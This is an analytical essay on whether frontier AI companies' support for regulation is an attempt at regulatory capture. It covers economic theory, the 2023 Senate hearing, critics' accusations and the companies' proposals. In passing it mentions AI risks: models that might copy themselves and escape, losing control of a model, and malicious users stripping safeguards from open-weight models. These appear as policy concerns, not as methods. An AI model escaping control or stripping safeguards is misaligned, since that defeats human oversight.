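# Are frontier AI companies' calls for regulation an attempt at regulatory capture?

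## What is regulatory capture, and what would show that it is happening?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry turns its own regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest. Critics have accused frontier AI companies (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) of attempting it since May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license such models. The argument was still going on in December 2026. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that Congress consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. Amodei also suggested giving the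 government authority to block training or releases, arguing that only a law can make every developer comply. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan obvious "regulatory capture", saying it would impose fixed costs "that big labs can absorb" and would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use.

### Why an industry might want regulation

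The theory behind the charge goes back to George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, claimed that industries as a rule acquire their regulation, which then operates mainly for their benefit. He was arguing against the view that governments regulate industries to protect the public. The phrase "regulatory capture" does not occur in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*; later readers attached it. Stigler listed four ways an industry might use the state's power to coerce people, which no company lawfully has: to get a direct subsidy, to keep out new rivals, to hinder substitutes for its product (butter producers, for example, would like the state to suppress margarine), and to fix prices.

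Control of entry is the part most relevant to AI. An industry with political power could ask for a subsidy, but Stigler argued that it usually doesn't because new firms would enter and share the money until little remained for anyone. A barrier to entry avoids this problem by keeping new firms out. He therefore hypothesized that every industry with enough political power will seek to control entry. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line to start since the board's creation in 1938. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had used its power to insure new banks to cut the rate of entry into commercial banking by 60 per cent.

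Oil import quotas illustrate why voters put up with this. By Stigler's figures, the quotas cost Americans $5 billion a year or more, and he thought voters would have rejected them in a direct and informed vote. But nobody holds referendums on import quotas, and the cost to each motorist is too small to organise over. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson the conclusion that a compact group of producers will organise more successfully than a scattered public.

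Stigler tested the idea on state limits for trucks. By the early 1930s every US state limited their size and weight, and the railways were losing short-haul freight to them. If the railways had influenced the limits, states where rail hauls were short should have had the tightest ones. Stigler found this pattern after accounting for the number of trucks on farms and the quality of the roads. Together with the length of rail hauls, these factors explained about half of the variation between states in the limit for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana favoured the railways more directly. They allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of payload if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train.

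Stigler did not think that industries get everything they want, because politics gives small firms more weight than the market does. Under the 1959 oil quotas, for example, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 per cent. This is a reason not to assume that rules on AI would turn out as the largest companies wish. Later economists have also qualified his main claim. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of his article's weaknesses. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the milder view that Sam Peltzman came to, that a rule may improve health or safety on balance and still favour big firms. Large drug makers bear the cost of proving a drug safe and effective more easily than small ones do, and the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer, drove many small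 banks out of business. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies the harsher view to AI, arguing that large technology companies will shape the rules that should constrain them, and that general law on fraud, injury and contract rarely needs to be supplemented by new statutes.

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how rules of this kind win public support. After joining the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976, Yandle was surprised to find that companies did not always oppose costly rules, and sometimes feared that he would succeed in getting rid of them. He illustrates this with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them too, because the laws shut their competitors for a day.

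Sunday closing may be a good law even though bootleggers profit from it. Their profit is a reason to check the law's details closely for restrictions that the Baptists' purpose doesn't require. In the AI case, a single company can be both Baptist and bootlegger, since its executives may fear the technology and also profit from the rule.

An industry can also gain by weakening rules. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) call this corrosive capture, in which organised firms make the rules, or their enforcement, less strict than the legislature intended or than the public interest would recommend. One of their examples is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to federal thrifts and national banks. Carpenter and Moss observe that most of the recent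 alarm about capture has concerned this corrosive kind and has little in common with Stigler's airlines. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who had similar worries. The experts mainly feared an absence of rules, weak rules, or rules that stress some goals at the expense of others.

### The standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss wrote partly because they thought scholars and journalists alleged capture too easily. They define capture as regulation, as written or as applied, moving consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the intent and action of the industry itself. Someone who alleges capture therefore has to say what would serve the public, specifically enough for evidence or argument to prove them wrong. They also have to show that policy moved away from that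 and towards what the industry wanted, that the industry intended the move, and that it did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Much of the disagreement about capture in AI is over whether the proposed rules serve the public interest. Suppose that a rule does so if the reduction in the risk of serious harm outweighs the lost competition and delayed benefits. People who think that frontier models could soon help to build biological weapons, or escape human control, may conclude that a demanding licence passes this test, while people who think those fears are overblown will conclude that it fails. The two groups could agree on every fact about lobbying and still disagree about whether the result is capture. Critics who allege capture therefore need to address the size of the risk, and companies that cite the risk need to support their claims about it.

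The fact that a regulation benefits a firm is weak evidence of capture. Any regulation shifts income from someone to someone else, so a search for winners is virtually certain to succeed, as the economist Roger Noll put it in a passage that Carpenter and Moss quote. Carpenter and Moss give the example of a federal workplace limit on cotton dust. Large firms stopped asking for changes to the limit once they had complied with it, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi inferred that they valued it as a barrier to newcomers. He may be right, but a rule can also survive through inertia, because American institutions have many points at which change can be blocked, or because the public likes it. The same caution applies when an AI company supports a duty that it already meets. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, similarly argues that restaurant chains probably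 find it easier than small restaurants to comply with regulation, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with food safety rules than without them.

Lobbying is evidence of action, and sometimes of intent, but a company can lobby for a good rule, or lobby and fail. Scholars of capture have long quoted an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney wrote that the commission created by the Act satisfied the public's wish for supervision of the railways while supervising them almost in name only, and that it would grow friendlier to them with age. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter records a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter, and is not direct evidence that the commission went on to behave that way. Their definition of capture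 also requires that the industry knowingly push regulation away from the public interest. By that definition, a company that asks for a harmful licensing regime in the honest belief that it will prevent a catastrophe has made a mistake, possibly a very expensive one for its rivals, but has not engaged in capture.

A request for regulation is therefore at most attempted capture. It becomes capture if a government adopts the rule, the rule departs from the public interest, and the company knowingly helped cause that outcome. VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for oversight, on 12 September 2026, so that campaign had not yet changed policy. Corrosive capture is harder to date because its success may be a bill that dies in committee. A critic still has to show that the bill would have served the public and that industry pressure killed it.

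New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* describes Carpenter and Moss's definition as exceptionally demanding and notes that they admit probably no case meets it without controversy. Their closest candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, and even there they find it hard to prove the industry's causal role. They accept that they may miss real cases, but think over-diagnosis is currently the more common error. If hardly any case meets the definition, though, failing to meet it is weak evidence that capture did not occur. The definition is more useful as a list of separate questions about a case than as a yes-or-no test.

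Even proof of capture would not settle what to do about it. Carpenter and Moss call capture strong when the public would be better off with no regulation of the activity, or with a wholly new policy and agency. They call it weak when industry influence has reduced the benefits of regulation but left them positive overall. A drug-approval system that favours large companies but still keeps dangerous drugs off the market would be weakly captured at worst. Someone who argues that AI should be left unregulated because of capture would have to show that the capture is strong.

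### The rules in dispute

Many proposals target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) gives two reasons to start with these models: few companies build them, which makes the work easier for regulators to observe, and world-changing abilities are most likely to appear in them first. The strictest rule is licensing, which forbids training or releasing a model without government permission. Milder rules require companies to publish information about their safety practices, test their models or allow audits.

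Legislators have often used a compute threshold to decide which developers a rule binds. The rule applies only to those who train a model with more than a set amount of computation, which exempts small developers, at least at first. Ball objects that the frontier keeps moving, so a threshold that marks the frontier today will soon cover a far broader range of models and eventually reach smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Thresholds can also exempt frontier models. Reasoning models go through large-scale further training after the initial run, and many thresholds set before they appeared would have exempted them, although they were plainly at the frontier.

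An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer often cannot monitor how people use it, and a malicious user can remove its safeguards, frequently with very little computation, as Ball notes. A law requiring developers to guarantee such safeguards would therefore be nearly impossible for open-weight developers to obey, whatever its sponsors intended. Open-weight models also compete with the models that frontier companies sell, so Stigler would call them substitutes and would expect an industry with political power to want the state's help against them.

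### Three readings of the companies' requests

The *moat reading* is that the companies want strict rules because the rules would exclude rivals. A moat is a lasting advantage that keeps competitors from taking a company's customers, and regulation can create one by raising rivals' costs more than the company's own. This is both Stigler's hypothesis about entry and what Sacks alleges.

On the *weak-rules reading*, the companies endorse regulation in general to shape, soften or delay the rules that would bind them. This would be corrosive capture if it succeeded at the public's expense.

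On the *sincere reading*, the companies want binding rules mainly because they fear the risks and cannot slow down alone. A company that holds a model back loses customers to rivals that do not, and the danger remains. Amodei (2026) gives a version of this view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Amodei runs one of the companies, so he has an interest in the matter.

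If a reading is right about a company, one would expect to see roughly the following.

| Reading | Proposals | Conduct on binding bills | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moat | Licences or costly fixed duties that reach small developers and open-weight models, with few exemptions | Supports strict bills; resists amendments that spare smaller rivals | Pays to pass strict rules with a wide reach |
| Weak-rules | General principles, voluntary standards, late starting dates, preemption of stricter state laws | Praises regulation and opposes or dilutes the particular bill | Pays to defeat strict bills and the politicians behind them |
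| Sincere | Enforceable duties that fall mainly on the company itself and its largest rivals | Supports such bills even when they cost it money or political favour | Pays to pass rules that would restrict its own business |

A speech in favour of regulation fits every row, so it gives almost no help in choosing between them. Support for a strict bill, or money spent to pass one, is evidence against the weak-rules reading but doesn't distinguish between the other two. That depends on whom the rules would burden. Amodei's defence, as Kahn reports it, is that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors, and that many of the rules it has favoured exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models. If a bill does contain such an exemption, that is evidence against the simple moat reading. But it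 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a fixed threshold may catch smaller companies later, and a rule that slows only the largest companies may suit whichever of them is ahead. Karpf (2026) remarked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei proposed to slow.

Support for restrictions on open-weight models is just as ambiguous, because the restrictions would remove a competitor and also address a real difficulty with safeguards. Opposition to a bill is ambiguous too. A company that wants weak rules would be expected to oppose it, but a sincere company may oppose a bill it thinks is badly drafted, and a company seeking a moat would oppose one that bound only itself. The interpretation of support for federal preemption depends on what would replace the state laws. Supporting a federal standard that is at least as strict is compatible with sincerity,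 but supporting preemption with little or nothing in their place is hard to explain except as an attempt to get weak rules.

A company risks little by endorsing a bill that is certain to pass or certain to fail, so positions it took while the outcome was open deserve more weight. If it supported a bill only after amendments, it matters who asked for them and whose duties they reduced. The most informative amendment would reduce the duties of small developers but not those of the largest companies. A large company that wanted protection from competitors should resist such an amendment, one that wanted weak rules would ask for the same relief for itself, and a sincere one should accept it unless it had grounds to think the small developers' models dangerous.

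## Who has made the charge, and what exactly do they claim?

### The Senate hearing of May 2023

Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI companies. According to the official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024), Altman opened by suggesting "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above some capability threshold. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to plead for regulation.

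Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether an agency should issue licences and be able to revoke them, and Altman agreed to both. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific rules. Altman proposed a licensing agency, a set of safety tests (for example, whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers) and independent audits. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licences for the much more powerful systems he expected, and that existing models did not need them.

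Altman also told Senator Jon Ossoff that a new law should not stop small companies, open-source models or researchers working at a smaller scale. He thought the easiest way to draw the line was by the amount of computation used in training, though he would have preferred a test of what a model can do. GeekWire reported him saying that oversight should focus heavily on the few companies able to train such models, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

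Other answers from Altman gave suspicious listeners more grounds for suspicion. When Cory Booker brought up the concentration of power in a few companies, Altman replied that only a small number would ever build the most advanced models. He said this had dangers but also benefits, because a regulator would have fewer companies to watch. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules. Altman said he loved his current job, but offered to send recommendations of people who could do it.

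Marcus brought up regulatory capture by name later in the hearing. He feared that the government would look busy while nothing really changed, and that compliance would keep out small companies because only large ones could handle the burden. Altman also called it a danger that regulation might impose burdens that OpenAI could handle and a smaller company could not. Altman, whom critics would accuse of seeking capture, had therefore acknowledged from the start how it could happen.

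Industry and public-interest witnesses did not line up neatly for and against licences. Marcus also wanted a federal agency, with a safety review before wide release like the one the Food and Drug Administration applies to drugs. IBM, the oldest and most established company at the hearing, opposed a new agency. Montgomery asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI through existing regulators, and would accept licences only for some tools.

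The accusation followed within days. Americans for Prosperity, a free-market campaign group, argued in *Congress should not create Sam Altman’s regulatory moat for AI* that a licence would raise compliance costs, hinder competition and help China to catch up. Stability AI, a company that released open models, had already sent the senators a paper on why such models matter for transparency and competition, according to beSpacific's *Senate Judiciary Committee Hearing*. In June the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists to AI in an essay called *Why AI Will Save the World*. His bootleggers were chief executives who would profit from a government-approved cartel of AI vendors, protected from start-ups and open-source competition.

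### Open models and the autumn of 2023

The best-known statements of the charge came from two AI researchers in October 2023. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and was later chief scientist at Baidu, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were creating fear that AI could cause human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. Lobbyists, he said, were using that fear to argue for laws that would badly damage open-source developers. He thought that the worry about extinction was misguided, that licensing was a bad way to make AI safer, and that the two ideas together would crush innovation.

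In a post on X at the end of the month, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, of lobbying on a massive scale and attempting to capture the regulation of the AI industry. LeCun was replying to the physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns on the risks of AI. He said that warnings from Tegmark and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio gave ammunition to companies that wanted a monopoly, though he did not accuse the three of wanting one themselves. If the warnings succeeded, he argued, a handful of companies would control AI. Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of what LeCun had said.

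LeCun said the lobbying was aimed at a ban on open AI research and development. None of the three executives had publicly asked for one, and Altman had asked the Senate for an exemption. His inference has some basis, though, because a duty to guarantee a model's safeguards could effectively ban open-weight models. The posts and interviews of 2023 offered little evidence on whether the companies wanted that effect, beyond the fact that they would benefit.

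On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Investors at Andreessen Horowitz, the venture firm that Andreessen co-founded, organised a letter objecting to the order, which LeCun signed. They argued that the order could restrict open-source AI and impose duties designed for very large companies on small ones, and that open source kept software safe and free from monopoly. LeCun and Ng also signed a statement that Mozilla published that week. Its signatories conceded that people can abuse open models, but said that the same is true of proprietary ones, and that hasty regulation of the wrong kind could concentrate power. The claim about concentrating power is more careful than Ng's or LeCun's own, because it can be true whatever the companies' motives are.

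LeCun repeated the charge in November 2025, after Anthropic reported a cyberattack in which the attackers had used AI and Senator Chris Murphy expressed alarm. According to Fortune (2025), LeCun told Murphy, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture," and said they were using dubious studies to scare everyone so that the government would act against open-source models.

### From OpenAI to Anthropic

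Altman was the first target, but by late 2025 Anthropic had become the main one. That October, its co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of the technology he was helping to build. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, replied on X. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that he accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said it was principally responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. According to The Decoder, the attack was probably connected to Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California law on transparency and whistleblower protection.

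Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and an early backer of OpenAI, defended Anthropic, and that Amodei rebutted Sacks while aligning himself with Vice-President J. D. Vance. Amodei argued in part that Anthropic would gain nothing from harming start-ups, because they are among its most important customers. This is a good reply to the claim that Anthropic wants to damage start-ups in general, but a weaker one to the narrower claim that it wants fewer start-ups training their own models, since a start-up that gives up on its own model may well become a customer.

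The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece, makes that narrower claim in detail. It argues that suppressing open-source models would force the businesses that use them to buy access from a company such as Anthropic. It also argues that Anthropic, unlike a ten-person start-up, has the staff to comply with complex rules. It treats Amodei's support for AI chip export controls as a third part of the same programme.

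Sacks repeated his accusation in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker went on *All-In*, the podcast Sacks co-hosts. Baker said that, according to several people he trusted, Amodei thought Anthropic could eventually be the world's only private company. Kahn reported that a spokeswoman for Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense", and that Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not directly addressed it. Baker then thanked an Anthropic employee for setting the record straight, but said the larger issue was that many serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of the story and believed it because it fitted Amodei's public messaging. The story is very weak evidence about Amodei's aims, because it is second-hand and people's willingness to believe it mostly reflects his reputation among investors.

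Sacks also objected to regulation itself. He argued that any agency for AI would be a "DMV for AI" (the Department of Motor Vehicles is the American byword for slow offices), where models would wait for approval while China built without such limits. He thought frontier AI was too powerful to centralise, and said Amodei thought it was too powerful to distribute. Delays and lost ground to China would be drawbacks of regulation even if no company had asked for it, so they aren't evidence of capture.

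In September 2026, Amodei called for slowing frontier AI development, and several hostile columns appeared. Writing from the right, Erick Erickson, in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), described capture as a company taking control of the people who enforce a law it cannot repeal. His first example, like Stigler's, was the Civil Aeronautics Board. No American statute licensed AI models then, so there was no enforcer to take over, and his example can only be a forecast of what an AI agency would become. His other complaint concerned existing antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. An agreement to slow down together might resemble one. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a reprint of the column, led with his demand that the companies stop pretending they need that law suspended to "form a cartel".

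From the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called President Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf's objection was also about who should set the pace. In October Anthropic's draft federal bill leaked, and some of the angriest responses came from AI safety campaigners. They thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. By 3 December the question had come up again on the right, where The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) asked who stood to benefit most from the rules Amodei was proposing.

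### Three different charges

These critics use the same phrase for at least three claims, and the claims need different evidence.

In a version of the moat reading, Ng and LeCun claim that companies exaggerate the danger of AI to get rid of open models. Their claim holds only if the fear is unfounded, or at least inflated, and the companies are using it deliberately. It would be weaker if the risks turned out to be serious, or if the companies' proposals left open models alone.

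A second claim is that any regulator will end up serving the largest companies, whatever anyone intends. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, argued that the regulation Amodei wants would benefit only Anthropic and other companies rich enough to meet its requirements. This claim follows Stigler. Amodei could be sincere about the risks and still help to create an agency that protects Anthropic, so this is the hardest of the three claims to answer with evidence about motives. Kahn's comparison with restaurants suggests that it is also the easiest to overstate.

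Noah and the safety campaigners instead fear that companies helping to write their own rules will write weak ones. Lovely's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* quotes a related suspicion, that talk about distant catastrophe is a way to "take all the air out of the room" and so prevent meaningful action now. Supporters of this weak-rules reading usually think that AI is dangerous or already harmful, and they want stricter laws written by someone other than the companies.

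The first and third claims lead to opposite predictions about the same bill. If Ng is right, Anthropic's draft should have been strict enough to deter open-source developers, but the safety campaigners found it too lenient. A critic who cites both complaints as evidence of a single plot needs to explain how the same rule could be both too strict and too weak.

At the hearing, Marcus described a way to reconcile the two views. A rule could be expensive to comply with and do very little for safety, such as a requirement to produce long compliance reports that nobody reads. A company with a large legal department would hardly notice it, a start-up might not survive it, and neither would have to change a model. Someone who wants to hold both views would need to point to rules like this, with a high fixed cost and little power to stop anything. A rule that exempts small developers but lets a regulator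 block the release of the largest companies' models is close to the opposite.

The second and third claims also conflict over the remedy. Noah wants the government to regulate without letting the companies design the rules. But if every regulator ends up serving incumbents, keeping Anthropic's lawyers away from the first draft only delays the problem. And people who believe companies will weaken any rule they can influence have no reason to want no rules at all, since that is the weakest arrangement. Reason and the safety campaigners can therefore both accuse Anthropic of self-interest, while each would say the other's preferred policy benefits the AI industry.

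Lovely, writing in 2024 about California's AI safety bill SB 1047, suggests another distinction, between licensing and liability. Licensing might give established companies an advantage, so the suspicion of capture has some basis there. SB 1047 relied instead on legal liability for catastrophic harm, which companies do not usually seek for themselves, and the industry opposed it fiercely and almost unanimously. A critic who saw the bill as the work of large companies would have to explain that opposition.

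### What the accusers stand to gain

Most of the people who allege capture also have money or careers at stake. When LeCun made his accusation in 2023, he worked for Meta, which let anyone download its Llama models for free and would have suffered from restrictions on open-weight models. Ng runs a fund that builds AI start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz invests in many young technology companies, but it also held shares in OpenAI, so its interests were mixed. Sacks is a venture capitalist. Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?* identifies Baker as chief investment officer of Atreides Management, an investment firm.

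Some defenders of regulation go further and argue that "capture" has itself become a lobbying slogan. A company that wants to avoid a rule can use the word to appeal both to people who distrust government and to people who distrust corporations, without discussing what the rule contains. If the accusation defeats a bill, the industry avoids regulation, and the accusation could itself have led to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture.

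This is a fair warning, but it can't settle anything alone. Dismissing every allegation of capture as lobbying is like dismissing every safety warning as marketing. Both dismissals rest on a guess about motive, and someone could make them just as easily if the allegation or the warning were true.

A speaker's interests matter more when listeners can't check what he says. When Baker passes on what unnamed people told him, or Amodei describes how hard Anthropic tries to help smaller competitors, listeners have to take the speaker's word for it, so it is reasonable to discount what each says in his own favour. That discount shouldn't apply to claims that anyone can check. If Ng says that a bill would burden open-source developers, readers can check his claim against the bill's text, whatever his investments.

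Both sides appear to have held their opinions before acquiring most of the relevant financial interests. Altman wrote in early 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, a statement Senator Richard Blumenthal read out at the 2023 hearing. Altman is therefore unlikely to have invented the fear to protect OpenAI's products, though he may since have found it useful. Among the critics, Ng compared worry about killer robots to worry about overpopulation on Mars, also in 2015, and LeCun argued in print against fear of an AI takeover in 2019, well before Meta released Llama. This timing counts against the crudest form of each accusation, that the other side doesn't believe what it says.

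Belief and interest can also reinforce each other. Altman told Kennedy at the hearing that he had no equity in OpenAI, which removed one obvious motive, but a chief executive without shares can still want the company to win. Someone who sincerely thinks that AI is dangerous, and that their own company is the most careful one building it, will easily conclude that the company's interest and the public interest coincide. That conclusion might be correct, but outsiders should check it. If it were wrong, Carpenter and Moss's requirement of knowing intent would keep the case from counting as capture.

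### Amodei's reply

Amodei has answered the charge at greater length than the other chief executives. In his post of 15 August 2026, replying to Baker, he objected to what he called a Silicon Valley shorthand that equates regulation with regulatory capture, and capture with concentrated power. He observed that many people elsewhere see regulation as restraining companies and protecting ordinary people. He considered both views too simple and said that everything depends on what the regulation contains.

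His most general argument in that post is that fair institutions can spread power out. Courts, for example, defend vulnerable people better than mob justice does, even if they may seem stuffy and elitist. He argued that AI tends to concentrate power with or without regulation because it rewards whoever has the most computing power, and that open-weight models only shift some of that power to other owners of chips. If so, AI would not be widely distributed even without regulation.

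The analogy with courts answers the claim that all regulation centralises power. It is less effective against Stigler's followers, who would reply that courts protect the weak only while they are independent of the strong, and who doubt that an AI agency would be independent. Amodei's point about chips is stronger because it challenges his critics' baseline. Sacks compares a regulated industry with an open, competitive one. If the unregulated industry would be highly concentrated anyway, the relevant comparison is between a concentrated industry with public oversight and one without it.

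In early December 2026 Amodei returned to the subject in a long post on X, answering a critic who doubted that Anthropic would support strong rules. *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), from the news site 凤凰网, includes a Chinese translation of the whole post. Amodei recalled that while working on SB 1047 in 2024 he had read public choice theory, the branch of economics that studies politics as the pursuit of private interests, to find out whether the warnings about capture were sound. He concluded that capture is real in some industries, but that the way critics apply the idea to AI makes basically no sense.

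He gave that verdict in an aside and did not explain which conditions for capture are missing in AI. Some of the usual ones are present. The frontier companies are few, well funded and easy to organise, they know far more about their models than any official does, and the harm from a bad rule would fall on a scattered public. To answer the charge more fully, he would need to explain why these conditions won't have the effect they had in aviation. The rest of the post describes bills that Anthropic says it tried to strengthen or save, which is evidence of the company's intentions more than of what a future regulator would do.

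Amodei also conceded that Anthropic is not free of bias, and asked safety campaigners not to dismiss its views reflexively when they suit the company. His example was the power to block a model's release. Campaigners prefer to give the government full discretion, while Anthropic prefers to make it justify its decision, for instance before a court. Anthropic's position looks self-protective, but Amodei argued that agencies with unlimited discretion often become lax because nothing forces them to follow a disciplined process, and that agencies that must defend their decisions tend to be more rigorous. He may be right, but the requirement would also give a company more opportunities to delay or defeat an order. A campaigner could also accept his observation about agencies and still ask that the model stay unreleased until the court has ruled.

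## What rules have the companies asked for, and whom would they bind?

The companies' proposals differ a good deal in which models they cover, who would examine those models and whether anyone could stop a release. Critics and defenders tend to sum the proposals up in a word or two, such as "licensing". Some are weaker or stricter than media coverage suggested.

### Licences for models that did not yet exist

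Altman's 2023 proposal was looser than the word "licensing" implies. SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted him recommending a "combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above a certain level of sophistication, with internal and external testing before release. Registration only informs the government that a model exists, whereas a licensing agency can refuse permission. In his spoken answers, Altman described the stricter version, an agency that could refuse. But he exempted all existing models, as well as smaller and open-source projects, so at first the rule would not have bound OpenAI or anyone else.

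Later that year, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) set out what such a regime might contain. Its contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as academics and think-tank researchers. According to a note in the paper, contributors did not necessarily agree with all of it, and their employers were not endorsing it. The paper is therefore better evidence of what people inside the companies thought than of what the companies wanted.

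The paper defines frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could be dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Developers cannot reliably predict which models will have such abilities, so the paper suggests starting with those trained on more than some very large amount of computation. Developers of these models would assess the risks and let outside experts examine the models, and they might need a licence to deploy them widely. The paper also considers requiring a licence to develop such a model, since thieves could steal it before release and companies use models internally first. It adds that licensing might be excessive for the models of 2023.

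On open models, Anderljung and colleagues went further than Altman had. They called open release an important public good, but thought it might be prudent not to open-source potentially dangerous frontier capabilities until someone could show that this was safe. LeCun therefore had some documentary basis when he alleged in October 2023 that the companies wanted to ban open AI research, since employees of two of the three companies he named had signed a paper that favoured withholding the most capable models from open release. But they had not suggested banning open models in general.

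The same paper warns that a regulator without enough expertise would depend on the industry for information, which could lead to capture. It adds that regulation can strengthen incumbents even when the regulator is expert, and that its designers should actively work against this. Its suggestions include cooling-off periods for officials who move into the industry and subsidies to help smaller organisations comply. People trying to shield their employers from competition would have little reason to publish ways to prevent that. But the list placed no burden on those employers unless the companies included its measures in their later proposals.

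### The retreat of 2024 and 2025

Altman next testified to Congress in May 2025, at a hearing about beating China in AI. Fortune (2025) described the senators as largely friendly and reported that Altman warned that ill-considered regulation could slow American companies down. He also argued against requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model, as a licence would. In 2023 he had said that greater capability would make licences necessary, and models had become much more capable in the two years between the hearings.

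During this period, Anthropic asked for transparency laws that would require developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents. The laws would not require outside testing or let officials block a model. An open-weight developer can publish a safety report as easily as anyone else, so rules like these do little to favour closed models.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei gave two reasons why Anthropic had asked for so little. The first was that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. The second was that measures such as transparency were not enough but had "felt like all that was possible". The first reason suggests that transparency was the right policy at the time. The second means that Anthropic asked for less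 than it believed necessary because it did not expect to get more.

### Two blueprints in June 2026

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) asks Congress to build on the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Large developers would publish their risk assessments, report serious incidents and hire an outside auditor every year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing office, would eventually have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

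In a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed each provision of the blueprint and concluded that the "mandatory" evaluation is closer to advisory. The missed-deadline rule makes it weakest when CAISI is overloaded. Khan also noted that the blueprint would staff CAISI with people from the AI companies but does not mention conflict-of-interest rules or cooling-off periods. OpenAI employees had contributed to the 2023 paper that suggested cooling-off periods.

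OpenAI would then have federal law preempt state laws on the same risks. In July its chief global affairs officer advised states to limit themselves to published risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits, and to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). If Congress and the states all took OpenAI's advice, developers would have real duties to disclose information and submit to tests, but no regulator could stop a release. This fits the view that the companies want weak rules better than the view that they want rules that keep out competitors.

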